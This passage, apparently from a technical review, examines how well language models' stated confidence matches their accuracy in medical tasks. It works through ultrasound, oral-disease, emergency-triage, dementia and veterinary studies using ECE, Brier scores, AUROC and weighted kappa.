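| Gemini 3 Pro, Top Weighted | 0.826 (0.731–0.920) | 0.122 (0.071–0.212) | 0.163 (0.109–0.220) |
| GPT-5, stated | 0.719 (0.613–0.826) | 0.176 (0.096–0.278) | 0.230 (0.164–0.296) |
| GPT-5, majority share | 0.740 (0.631–0.848) | 0.206 (0.130–0.299) | 0.219 (0.154–0.287) |
| GPT-5, R_H | 0.755 (0.647–0.863) | 0.140 (0.099–0.240) | 0.191 (0.135–0.252) |
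| GPT-5, Top Weighted | 0.767 (0.668–0.866) | 0.098 (0.074–0.211) | 0.185 (0.140–0.235) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated | 0.706 (0.602–0.810) | 0.340 (0.244–0.439) | 0.339 (0.275–0.409) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, majority share | 0.668 (0.562–0.775) | 0.304 (0.226–0.403) | 0.321 (0.247–0.399) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, R_H | 0.671 (0.565–0.778) | 0.266 (0.191–0.375) | 0.288 (0.216–0.363) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Top Weighted | 0.676 (0.568–0.785) | 0.192 (0.133–0.307) | 0.259 (0.203–0.317) |

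Using agreement between runs instead of stated confidence gave the clearest gain for Gemini. Its stated confidence was little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while agreement between its runs separated them fairly well, and the two intervals don't overlap. GPT-5's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Claude's stated confidence from one run had a higher AUROC than any score that needed all 20 runs, though that difference could also be due to chance.

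Han and colleagues conclude that the Top Weighted Score is the most reliable score, mainly because only it had a statistically significant relation with accuracy in all four models. That relation was weak for GPT-4o (AUROC 0.629, interval 0.509 to 0.749). They also devised the score after collecting the data and tested it on the same 94 cases, which they acknowledge could make it look more reliable than it is.

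I think arithmetic explains the improvement in ECE, since the confidence scores that did better are mostly just lower.

The Top Weighted Score is a share multiplied by a confidence, so it can never exceed either. R_H is also lower than the majority share unless the runs are unanimous or split almost evenly between two answers. All of these models were overconfident, so lower scores were enough to reduce the ECE. Han and colleagues suggest that R_H was better calibrated than the majority share because it uses the spread of the other answers. But the two scores' AUROCs differ by at most 0.015 in every model, so the spread added almost nothing to discrimination. If a model were right 95% of the time when 18 of its 20 runs agreed, the majority share of 0.90 would be closer to its accuracy than an R_H of 0.80.

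Claude's most common answer was right in 55.3% of cases, so giving every case a score of 0.553 would have produced a Brier score of 0.553 × 0.447 = 0.247, better than any of Claude's in the table. The same calculation gives 0.217 for GPT-5 and 0.200 for Gemini. Both models' Top Weighted Scores and R_H had better Brier scores than these, as did Gemini's majority share. GPT-4o's best Brier score was 0.368, worse than the 0.249 from a constant score.

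A perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have an average ECE of about 0.07 when measured on 94 cases with ten bins, so most of GPT-5's ECE of 0.098 could be noise.

### Why a model can be consistently wrong

Repeated runs estimate how likely the model is to give an answer, not how likely that answer is to be right. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the probability that the answer is right. If a model mistakes a harmless cyst for a solid tumour because of how it processes the image, it will probably do so in every run, since each run uses the same image, prompt and trained network. Randomness in choosing tokens can change the reasoning that follows, but it can't add an image feature that the model never detects.

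GPT-4o was nearly as consistent as Gemini, but it was right on 47% of the cases, compared with 72% for Gemini. Han and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 to 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.79 to 0.80 for Gemini. At these values, with five options, two runs on the same case gave the same answer more than 80% of the time. The ECE of GPT-4o's majority share was 0.413.

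A score that combines consistency with stated confidence can still be high for a wrong answer. A wrong answer that appears in all 20 runs at 95% confidence gets a Top Weighted Score of 0.95.

Voting has the same limit, since it corrects occasional errors only when the right answer is the model's most common one. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote over 20 runs is usually wrong. Voting raised Claude's number of right answers from 46 to 52 and lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68.

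### The cost of 20 calls

| Model | Mean time for one call | Mean time for 20 calls | Mean tokens for 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 seconds | 2 minutes | 87,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 seconds | 13 minutes | 110,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 seconds | 18 minutes | 178,000 |
| GPT-5 | 71 seconds | 29 minutes | 128,000 |

These times are the sum of the individual calls' times. A hospital could send all 20 calls at once, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of tokens it pays for. Five of GPT-5's 1,880 calls also stalled, taking more than 500 seconds each.

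Han and colleagues consider about ten runs enough. That may be too few for Gemini. Its Top Weighted Score correlated with accuracy at 0.32 after 5 runs, 0.46 after 15 and 0.52 after 20. For GPT-5, the correlation was already moderate after 5 runs.

### Almost equal Brier scores, very different ECEs

ECE and the Brier score mostly favoured the same scores in the ultrasound study, but they conflict in a study of mouth disease. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Gemini Pro 3 (presumably the model Google calls Gemini 3 Pro) on 200 patients from three Egyptian universities. Each patient had one of four autoimmune blistering diseases affecting the mouth, with 50 patients per disease. Between February and June 2026, the researchers gave each model a photograph and clinical information about each patient,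 but not the biopsy and immunofluorescence results that had established the diagnosis. The models had to choose one of the four diseases and assign probabilities to all four that added up to 100%.

| Measure (95% interval) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% (87.4–95.0) | 86.0% (80.5–90.1) |
| Brier score for the top diagnosis | 0.104 (0.091–0.117) | 0.109 (0.086–0.135) |
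| ECE, five bins | 0.251 (0.223–0.279) | 0.083 (0.052–0.127) |
| Largest gap in any bin | 0.400 | 0.159 |

Claude was more accurate, had almost the same Brier score and had three times the ECE. Abou-Bakr and colleagues call the calibration results "metric-dependent" and conclude that neither model is uniformly better calibrated. That undersells what the data can show, because the models also labelled their confidence in each answer as low, moderate or high:

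| Confidence level | Claude: answers | Claude: right | Gemini: answers | Gemini: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 18 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 94 | 92 | 72 | 52 |
| High (80–100%) | 88 | 88 | 128 | 120 |

Claude's levels separated right from wrong answers very well. Of its 16 errors, 14 were in the low group and none in the high group. Counting pairs in this table gives an AUROC of 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. (The AUROCs in the paper itself, 0.998 and 0.965, measure how well the probabilities separate one disease from the others.)

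The Brier decomposition shows how this cancels out. If each level's confidence had exactly matched its accuracy, the Brier score would be the uncertainty minus the resolution:

Claude: 0.0736 − 0.0483 = 0.0253

Gemini: 0.1204 − 0.0107 = 0.1097

Gemini's actual Brier score, 0.109, is about what its levels would have produced with perfect calibration. It is very slightly lower, which is possible because the probabilities also varied within each level. Claude's score, 0.104, is four times what its levels would have produced with perfect calibration. Claude's better accuracy and discrimination would have made its score about 0.084 lower than Gemini's, but poor calibration removed nearly all of that advantage.

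Invented probabilities illustrate the same point. Suppose Claude had given 0.45 to every answer in the low group, 0.60 to every moderate one and 0.88 to every high one. Given the table's counts of correct answers and a separate bin for each score, the ECE would be 0.251 and the Brier score 0.104, matching the reported figures.

### Underconfidence and what it means at the bedside

Claude's large ECE, 0.251, came mainly from underconfidence, which can be proved from the paper's figures. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence can contribute no more to the ECE than the error rate, which was 0.08 for Claude. Underconfidence must account for the remaining 0.171 or more, so Claude's mean confidence in its chosen diagnosis was at most 83%, at least 9 points below its accuracy.

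The confidence levels are consistent with this. Claude was right in 98% of its moderate-confidence answers, although the prompt defined moderate as 50 to 79%. But only 22% of its low-confidence answers were right, and the highest of four probabilities that add up to 100% is at least 25%. If the levels matched the probabilities, Claude was somewhat overconfident in these answers, though 18 answers are too few to be sure.

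The same argument doesn't show whether Gemini was overconfident or underconfident, because its error rate of 0.14 is larger than its ECE. Its accuracy was within the stated range at both confidence levels it used.

A doctor who reads "pemphigus vulgaris, 60%" will treat the diagnosis as barely more likely than not. In Claude's moderate group it was almost certainly right, so the doctor may unnecessarily refer the patient to another specialist or delay treatment. If the model is overconfident, a doctor who reads "90%" when the true figure is 70% may skip a test that would have caught the error. Overconfidence is usually worse than underconfidence for these diseases, because a definite diagnosis often needs a biopsy and immunofluorescence, and a doctor is more likely to order them after seeing a low score.

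On this sample, Claude's scores would also be more useful than Gemini's for deciding which cases to recheck, despite Claude's higher ECE. Rechecking Claude's 18 low-confidence answers would have caught 14 of its 16 errors. Rechecking Gemini's 72 moderate-confidence answers would have caught 20 of its 28 errors, and the other 8 had high confidence.

A clinic might not get the same results. In 12 of its errors, Claude mistook linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid, and Gemini made the same mistake on the same 12 patients. Linear IgA bullous dermatosis made up a quarter of the sample by design. When Abou-Bakr and colleagues recalculated accuracy for an illustrative mix in which it made up 5%, accuracy rose to 96.8% for Claude and 94.0% for Gemini. A different mix would also change the calibration figures.

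### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since these studies, with long reports on how they tested them, but even the tests closest to calibration don't measure it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists no test of stated confidence. It includes AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model must answer without looking anything up. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57, slightly below the earlier Mythos 5. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong answers.

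Under this scoring, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The test therefore rewards a model for recognising when its chance is above 50%, but does not measure whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Very different behaviour can also produce the same average. A model that answers everything and gets 78.5% right scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 60% right and 3% wrong and abstains on the rest. A nurse would much prefer the second model for sorting intake notes, provided someone reads the notes on which it abstains.

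The average can hide this kind of weakness, as it did for an earlier model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, reports that the model came first on the overall AA-Omniscience index but 15th on a component that measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have declined or admitted ignorance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports results on HealthBench Professional, which grades a model's written responses to clinicians against a list of criteria. GPT-6 Astra's length-adjusted score was 64.7 out of 100, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card also reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Neither section gives a calibration error.

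A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated, so a clinic that switches to one can't assume that answers scored at 80% confidence will be correct as often as they were before.

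## Emergency triage and incomplete records: how difficulty changes calibration

Unlike most exam questions, triage notes often omit information needed to reach the right answer. *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on the records of 16,107 adults who walked into the emergency department of a German university hospital between October 2023 and February 2024. The records held the patient's complaint, vital signs and any other information the triage nurse had entered. The models had to assign each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (needs life-saving treatment now) to 5 (needs no tests or procedures), and to choose between the emergency department and an urgent care practice.

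The models' agreement with the nurses' ESI levels, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' stated confidence ranged from 0.099 to 0.355, and most models were overconfident. No model's kappa was above 0.30 on the choice between emergency department and urgent care. When the researchers repeated runs, the output varied substantially in 23% of cases.

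### What weighted kappa measures

Plain accuracy treats a patient placed one level too low the same as a patient placed three levels too low. Quadratic-weighted kappa squares the distance between the two levels, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. It also corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (mean squared distance between model and nurse) / (mean squared distance if their levels were paired at random)

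κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Suppose nurses put 20 of 100 patients in level 2, 50 in level 3 and 30 in level 4. A model uses each level as often as the nurses do, agrees with them on 60 patients and is one level off on the other 40. The mean squared distance between their levels is 0.40. Pairing the model's levels with the nurses' at random would give an average of 0.98, so κ = 1 − 0.40/0.98 = 0.59. If 10 of the 40 errors were two levels off instead of one, κ would fall to 0.29, although accuracy would still be 60%. A model that put every patient in level 3 would agree with the nurses half the time and have a κ of 0.

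Kappa therefore doesn't measure how often a model was exactly right, which is what its confidence should match. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, a second hospital study, reports both kappa and accuracy. It compared the ratings of seven models from 2025 with the ESI levels that emergency physicians in Thessaloniki, Greece, had given 39,375 patients. The best two models, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, had a κ of about 0.467 and an accuracy of 61.7%. If a model with that accuracy usually gave 85% as its confidence, it would be overconfident by more than 20 percentage points.

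### Calibration when experts disagree

The reference label in the German study is the triage level that a single nurse chose during a busy shift. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, another triage study, warns that nurses' first assessments are prone to mistakes, and also uses Korean records whose triage levels a group of experts later reviewed.

Mistakes in the labels can make a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model assigns the correct triage level to 90% of patients and always states a confidence of 0.90, while the nurses who supply the labels are correct on 80%. If the model and the nurses make mistakes independently, and pick the same wrong level half the time when both are wrong, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 73% of patients. Scored against the nurses' labels, the model will seem overconfident by 17 percentage points.

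If a model is calibrated against the correct triage levels, wrong labels can't raise its ECE by more than the share of labels that are wrong, apart from chance. Errors in the nurses' triage levels could therefore account for the lowest ECE in the German study, 0.099, if the nurses were wrong on 10% of patients, but they would have to be wrong on more than a third to account for the highest, 0.355.

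Some patients have no single correct triage level. If seven of ten experienced nurses would choose level 3 and three would choose level 2, no model can match a randomly chosen nurse more than 70% of the time, and the calibrated score for "level 3" is 0.70. That score is the chance that a nurse would choose level 3, not the chance that the patient can safely wait, which only the patient's later course could establish. A hospital could estimate how much of a model's error comes from disagreement among its own staff by having several nurses label the same few hundred records.

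### What the prompt asked for

The wording of the prompt may matter as well. *Prompt for a) individual models and b) ensemble setting* is a file of triage prompts that doesn't name a study but matches the German one closely. It defines confidence as a number from 0 to 100 "reflecting certainty given data completeness and ambiguity" and says that missing values must lower it. It never mentions the chance that the level is correct. If the models followed this definition, the ECE tested their scores for a meaning the prompt hadn't given them. (A nurse who saw "85" on a screen would still read it as a probability.)

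The file also includes three solved examples, all without the patient's age or breathing rate. A patient with chest pressure and a numb left arm gets level 2 with a confidence of 70, one with four months of shoulder pain gets level 4 with 30, and one who has forgotten an asthma inhaler gets level 5 with 70. Because the confidence scores in these examples are low, one might have expected underconfidence.

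Only one method in the German study reached substantial agreement with the nurses (κ = 0.747). According to the prompt file, this method splits the decision into steps, with GPT-5.1 answering up to four separate questions: whether the patient needs life-saving treatment, whether the situation is high-risk, how many types of resources (such as blood tests or imaging) the patient needs, and whether the vital signs are dangerous. Ordinary code then converts the answers into a triage level. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompting seems to matter more than the choice of model. However, the file describes the stepwise method only for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, so a comparison with the same model using the ordinary prompt is needed before crediting the steps. The stepwise prompts also don't ask for a confidence score, so the method that agreed best with the nurses may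 have had no stated confidence to calibrate.

Variation between runs limits how accurate a model can be. If a model gives the same patient two different levels in two runs, at least one of them is wrong. If this happens for 23% of patients, the model can be right in at most 88.5% of runs, and any higher average confidence is too high. Short written cases seem to produce less variation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* ran six models three times on 50 such cases with three possible answers. The share of cases with the same answer in all three runs ranged from 78% for Claude to 96% for a model called AQ.

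### Overconfident on hard tests, underconfident on easy ones

Label errors and wording aside, triage may produce overconfidence simply because it is hard. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on general questions with 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They preregistered the study, meaning that they published their plan of analysis in advance. Across all the tests, the models' average stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. Averaging the 11 models' results on four of the tests gives a more varied picture:

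| Test | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from law-school admission tests | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| True/false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| Reading questions from college admission tests | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 points |

Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have known about it in people since the 1970s. Factors other than difficulty also affect calibration, since the models were more underconfident on the reading questions than on the slightly easier science trivia.

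The logic puzzles show that difficulty depends on the model. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) solved about 96% of them, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven solved 37%, with an average confidence of 78%. The two groups differed by 59 percentage points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence on the same questions.

These tests also differ in subject and format, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have reached, and the model predicts their age at death and gives the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables provide the true probability. The models' confidence averaged 34.2% for predictions within 1 year, compared with a true probability of 9.6%, and 80.5% for predictions within 20 years, compared with 92.0%.

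### Why scores that barely move produce this pattern

Suppose a model's average confidence rises with its accuracy a along a straight line:

confidence = α + β × a

If β is 1 and α is 0, the model is calibrated at every level of difficulty. If β is less than 1, then

overconfidence = confidence − a = α − (1 − β) × a

which shrinks as accuracy rises and passes through zero at a = α / (1 − β). The model is overconfident on anything harder than that and underconfident on anything easier. No bias towards boasting is needed, only scores that respond too little.

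The two LifeEval results give β = (80.5 − 34.2) / (92.0 − 9.6) = 0.56 and α = 28.8, so the crossing point is at an accuracy of about 66%. It differs on other tests, and in the table above it is somewhere between 82% and 94%.

If β is 0, confidence is constant and every point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. In Naderi and colleagues' study of gastroenterology questions, confidence was almost the same on easy and hard questions. Michael and colleagues measured the effect in LifeEval as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the other six averaged 0.732.

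Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. But it found almost no such use in Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers, and that model's slope was only 0.18, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

A model can show the hard-easy effect while being perfectly calibrated overall. Suppose half of a hospital's triage notes are easy, with 95% of the model's answers right, and half are hard, with 55% right. If the model can't tell them apart and gives every answer a confidence of 0.75, it is perfectly calibrated overall, because 75% of its answers are right. But it is underconfident by 20 points on the easy notes and overconfident by 20 on the hard ones. These errors cancel because calibration is measured across all answers with the same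 score, regardless of difficulty. If the hospital starts sending the easy notes to a pharmacist and only the hard ones to the model, the model becomes overconfident by 20 points overall, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

For the same reason, researchers can produce the effect by accident. If they define "hard" questions as those a model got wrong, accuracy in that group is zero and any confidence is overconfidence. LifeEval avoids this by using the life tables to define difficulty. A comparable test in triage would define hard records as those on which several nurses disagree, and compare the models' confidence and accuracy on these records with those on the rest.

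### Are people any better?

A hospital choosing between a model's confidence and a person's would want to know which is better calibrated. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 2023 to early 2025 with paid online participants on five tasks: predicting American football results, predicting Oscar winners, recognising sketches, and answering two sets of trivia questions. Both groups estimated how many answers they would get or had got right, and the calibration error was the gap between that estimate and the true number. In 24 comparisons, the model's error was smaller than people's in 13, larger in 7 and about the same in 4.

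The sketches, tested in 2024, produced the largest failure. Each participant tried to recognise 20 drawings:

| | Recognised | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after they had done the task, while both models' estimates became less accurate. Gemini recognised about one of 20 sketches but afterwards estimated that it had recognised 14. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates, however, improved in both trivia studies.

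On 22 difficult trivia questions in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 16.2 right on average and afterwards estimated 15.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash got only 9.8 right but estimated 16.5, which was higher than Sonnet's estimate. People got 11.5 right and estimated 9.7, fewer than the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin. Like Sonnet, they underestimated their scores, so people don't always overrate themselves on hard tests. These results don't show how a triage nurse would compare with a model, because the volunteers were not experts and the questions were not medical.

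### When the right answer is missing

Triage records often lack information the decision depends on, and a model's confidence should fall when they do. In August 2026, Tahermazandarani and colleagues reported two experiments on "missing clinical information" using the 500 Indian exam questions described earlier, but neither experiment removed any facts about a patient.

In the first, the researchers added warnings to the prompt, the strongest of which said that the information might not be enough for a certain diagnosis. Confidence hardly fell. GPT-5's average went from 0.809 to 0.798 and GPT-4o's from 0.909 to 0.895. The researchers count this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, which seems unfair. The questions were as complete as before and accuracy barely changed, so a calibrated model had no reason to lower its scores. (GPT-4o had a reason to lower them anyway, since it was overconfident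 to begin with.)

In the second experiment, the correct option was replaced with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and only this replacement counted as right.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, option deleted | Confidence, original | Confidence, option deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 0.809 | 0.691 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 0.909 | 0.863 |
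| GPT-4o mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 0.901 | 0.871 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 0.908 | 0.970 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 0.987 | 0.998 |

Confidence fell far less than accuracy in the three OpenAI models and rose in the two small open ones. GPT-5 had the second-lowest accuracy but also the largest drop in confidence. Only about 23% of its wrong answers had a confidence above 0.8, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. Rechecking low-confidence answers would therefore have caught most of GPT-5's errors, though the number of correct answers also rechecked would depend on the threshold.

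The accuracy figures somewhat overstate the failure. The question still described the patient completely, so a model that knew the diagnosis would find it missing from the list, and "insufficient information" would be inaccurate. "None of the above" would have been a fairer option, although Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that including it also hurt calibration.

### A dementia study that did remove facts

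In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 artificial cases of patients with memory problems and asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, whether each one pointed to Alzheimer-type decline or to the effects of depression. The evidence in each case was strong, moderate or evenly balanced, and either clear, contradictory or incomplete. Incomplete cases lacked, for example, memory test results or a relative's account. Nazzal ran each case with three versions of the prompt, for 135 trials in all.

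Leaving out the 27 trials with evenly balanced evidence, the model was right 93.5% of the time with a mean confidence of 78.4%. It was therefore underconfident by 15 points, as one would expect on an easy test. The averages by type of information are:

| Information | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 84% |
| Incomplete | 94% | 73% |
| Contradictory | 86% | 78% |

Missing facts lowered confidence more than they lowered accuracy. Nazzal estimates that they reduced confidence by about 5 points across all trials, after adjusting for the strength of the evidence. Contradictory facts reduced accuracy more than missing facts did, but had no clear effect on confidence after the same adjustment. This is worrying for triage, because software can easily detect an empty field but not a nurse's note that conflicts with the vital signs.

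Among the contradictory cases, accuracy fell only when moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline came with signs of depression. The model was right in 44% of these trials, but its mean confidence was 73%. It mostly chose depression, so a patient like this might wait longer for a dementia assessment.

The 44% is four right answers out of nine, from three cases with three prompts each. Even if the nine trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 14% to 79%, which includes the stated confidence of 73%. A model that was right 73% of the time would get four or fewer right in about 7% of such samples, and this was the worst of 12 conditions. The result is weak evidence that the model is overconfident on cases of this kind, but it is a good reason to write more of them.

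Nazzal also prompted the model for a yes/no answer on whether more information was needed. The answer was yes in all 27 trials with evenly balanced evidence, yet average confidence in the chosen diagnosis was still 64 to 71%. For incomplete records, the yes/no answer may be a more useful warning than the confidence score.

GPT-5.5, a stronger model, was more accurate but almost equally confident. It got every case right with a mean confidence of 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is undefined because it gave no wrong answers. The cases are now too easy to show how the best models behave when they make mistakes.

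### Differences between specialties

If difficulty changes calibration, the same model may be calibrated differently across a hospital's departments. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 exam questions from 11 medical fields. Their main confidence measure was how much the answers varied over ten runs, much like R_H in the ultrasound study.

Calibration varied by field and type of question, and the most accurate model was often not the best calibrated. In children's medicine, DeepSeek-R1 70B answered 89% of questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 85%, but Llama had the better Brier score. OpenBioLLM 70B, a model with extra medical training, was the most accurate on questions about procedures, at 72%, but had the worst calibration on them and the worst discrimination (how well the scores separate right from wrong answers). Discrimination was also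 generally worse on the harder types of question.

Small differences in ECE between specialties may be due to chance. The six most common specialties had 145 questions each, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an ECE of 0.05. In some comparisons, Testoni and Calixto also average the ECE with the Brier score, which depends on accuracy, so some of the differences they attribute to calibration will be differences in accuracy.

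Speech-language pathology was the most extreme field. Each of the ten models answered only 27 to 35% of its questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. DeepSeek-R1 70B, by comparison, answered 93% of the clinical psychology questions from the same collection correctly. The speech-language pathology questions may be very hard, but such low accuracy across ten very different models could also come from errors in the answer key, which someone should check before concluding that the models are overconfident.

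## Veterinary records: rare deaths and good average calibration

The invented triage model in the first section called every patient "not an emergency", so it was accurate and perfectly calibrated but missed every emergency. Something similar can happen with real veterinary records. In *Predictive Modeling and Explainable AI for Veterinary Safety Profiles*, Sholehrasa, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two language models on such records, and one missed 93% of the deaths.

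### Predicting deaths from drug reports

The researchers, at Kansas State University, used the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of adverse events (unwanted effects reported after a drug treatment) in animals. It holds 1,279,530 reports on 94 species, which veterinarians, owners, drug companies and academic institutions submitted between 1987 and early 2025. The reports give details such as the animal's species, age and weight, the drugs it received, the adverse event and the outcome. The researchers added chemical properties of the drugs, such as molecular weight. After cleaning, about 280,000 reports had a definite outcome, 85% of them "Recovered" and 15% "Death". The models had to predict which of these two outcomes each report had.

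The language models were Google's Gemma 3 27B (2025) and a version of Microsoft's Phi 3 (2024). The researchers turned each report into a line of text such as "age: 5 | gender: female | species: Dog" and put it in a prompt with either zero or five solved examples. They also trained conventional models on 80% of the labelled reports. One of the best was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

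| Model | Accuracy | Deaths found | Recoveries recognised | "Death" answers per 1,000 reports | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Recovered" | 85% | 0% | 100% | 0 | – |
| Phi 3, no examples | 86% | 9% | 99% | 22 | 61% |
| Phi 3, five examples | 85% | 7% | 98% | 28 | 38% |
| Gemma 3, no examples | 82% | 37% | 90% | 141 | 40% |
| Gemma 3, five examples | 78% | 73% | 79% | 288 | 38% |
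| CatBoost | 95% | 83% | 96% | 159 | 79% |

(The first row and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates and the 15% share of deaths. The published rates are rounded, so the last column could be off by several points.)

With five examples, Phi 3 was exactly as accurate as a rule that labels every report "Recovered". Gemma 3 was less accurate than that rule but found ten times as many deaths as Phi 3. Choosing between the two models by accuracy would therefore favor Phi 3, even though it is nearly useless for finding deaths.

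The examples made Gemma 3 answer "Death" twice as often, and about the same share of those answers were correct. That share would normally fall if the model had only become more likely to answer "Death", so the examples seem to have helped it identify which animals die. They didn't help Phi 3, which identified slightly fewer deaths and produced more false positives.

CatBoost was far better than either language model, but it learned from about 224,000 reports, while the language models received at most five. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which kind of model would do better with the same information. Newer language models might also do better than these two.

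The reports also contain clues that a veterinarian treating a sick animal wouldn't have. In poultry, abnormal findings from a necropsy, the examination of a dead animal, were among CatBoost's strongest predictors of death. The researchers also removed reports of euthanised animals because these lacked the information needed to classify them, so a clinic where many deaths are by euthanasia would have a different mix of cases.

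### A thousand reports at 85% confidence

The paper gives no confidence scores for the language models, so the scores here are invented. Suppose Phi 3, with five examples in the prompt, had stated a confidence of 0.85 for every report. Among 1,000 reports, its answers would look like this:

| Answer | Animal died | Animal recovered | All | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recovered" at 0.85 | 139 | 833 | 972 | 86% |
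| "Death" at 0.85 | 11 | 17 | 28 | 38% |
| All | 150 | 850 | 1,000 | 84% |

(The shares come from the unrounded counts.)

Phi 3 would be right about 844 times in 1,000, with a confidence of 0.85 each time, so its ECE would be 0.0065, lower than any ECE measured in the earlier sections. Yet it would label about 140 of the 150 deaths "Recovered" at 85% confidence.

As in the worked example, a model has almost no calibration error if its confidence score is constant and close to its accuracy. When one class is rare, a model can achieve this without learning anything about individual cases, by always predicting the common label and using that label's frequency as its confidence score.

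The Brier score doesn't reveal the problem either. If each model's confidence had equalled its accuracy on every report, Phi 3's Brier score would be 0.844 × 0.156 = 0.132, and Gemma 3's, with five examples, would be 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.172. Phi 3 would have the better score because it was right more often, which came from nearly always giving the common answer. A density plot wouldn't show which animals died, because each model's confidence scores would form a single spike.

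Phi 3's confidence of 0.85 in its "Recovered" answers is accurate, since 86% of those animals did recover. But the answer gives a veterinarian almost no new information, because it lowers the risk of death only from 15%, the rate among all the animals, to 14.3%. The same answer from Gemma 3 with five examples would lower the risk to 5.7%, and from CatBoost to about 3%.

### Checking each label separately

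The table also shows a second problem, which is that Phi 3 was overconfident when it predicted "Death". At a confidence of 0.85, it was right 38% of the time, a gap of 47 points. There were only 28 of these predictions, so they hardly affect the ECE, which is an average.

Per-class calibration, described in the worked example, uses the probability of death for every report. "Recovered" at 0.85 becomes a death probability of 0.15, and "Death" at 0.85 stays at 0.85. The calibration error for the class "Death" is then

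0.972 × |0.143 − 0.15| + 0.028 × |0.382 − 0.85| ≈ 0.02

This is about three times the overall ECE, but it is still small enough to look excellent because the formula weights each gap by the number of reports. A study of a rare class should therefore publish the gap and the count for each group of scores as well as the weighted average gap.

A model can have perfect per-class calibration and still miss every death. If it gave all 1,000 reports a death probability of 0.15, it would have no calibration error for either class but would find none of the 150 deaths. This failure is visible in recall, the share of deaths that a model labels as deaths, which would be 0% for that model and is 7% for Phi 3.

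Recall alone can also mislead, because a model that always answers "Death" has a recall of 100%. It needs to be read together with the share of "Death" answers that are right. Gemma 3 with five examples would find about 110 of the 150 deaths and raise about 179 false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a missed death is compared with a false alarm.

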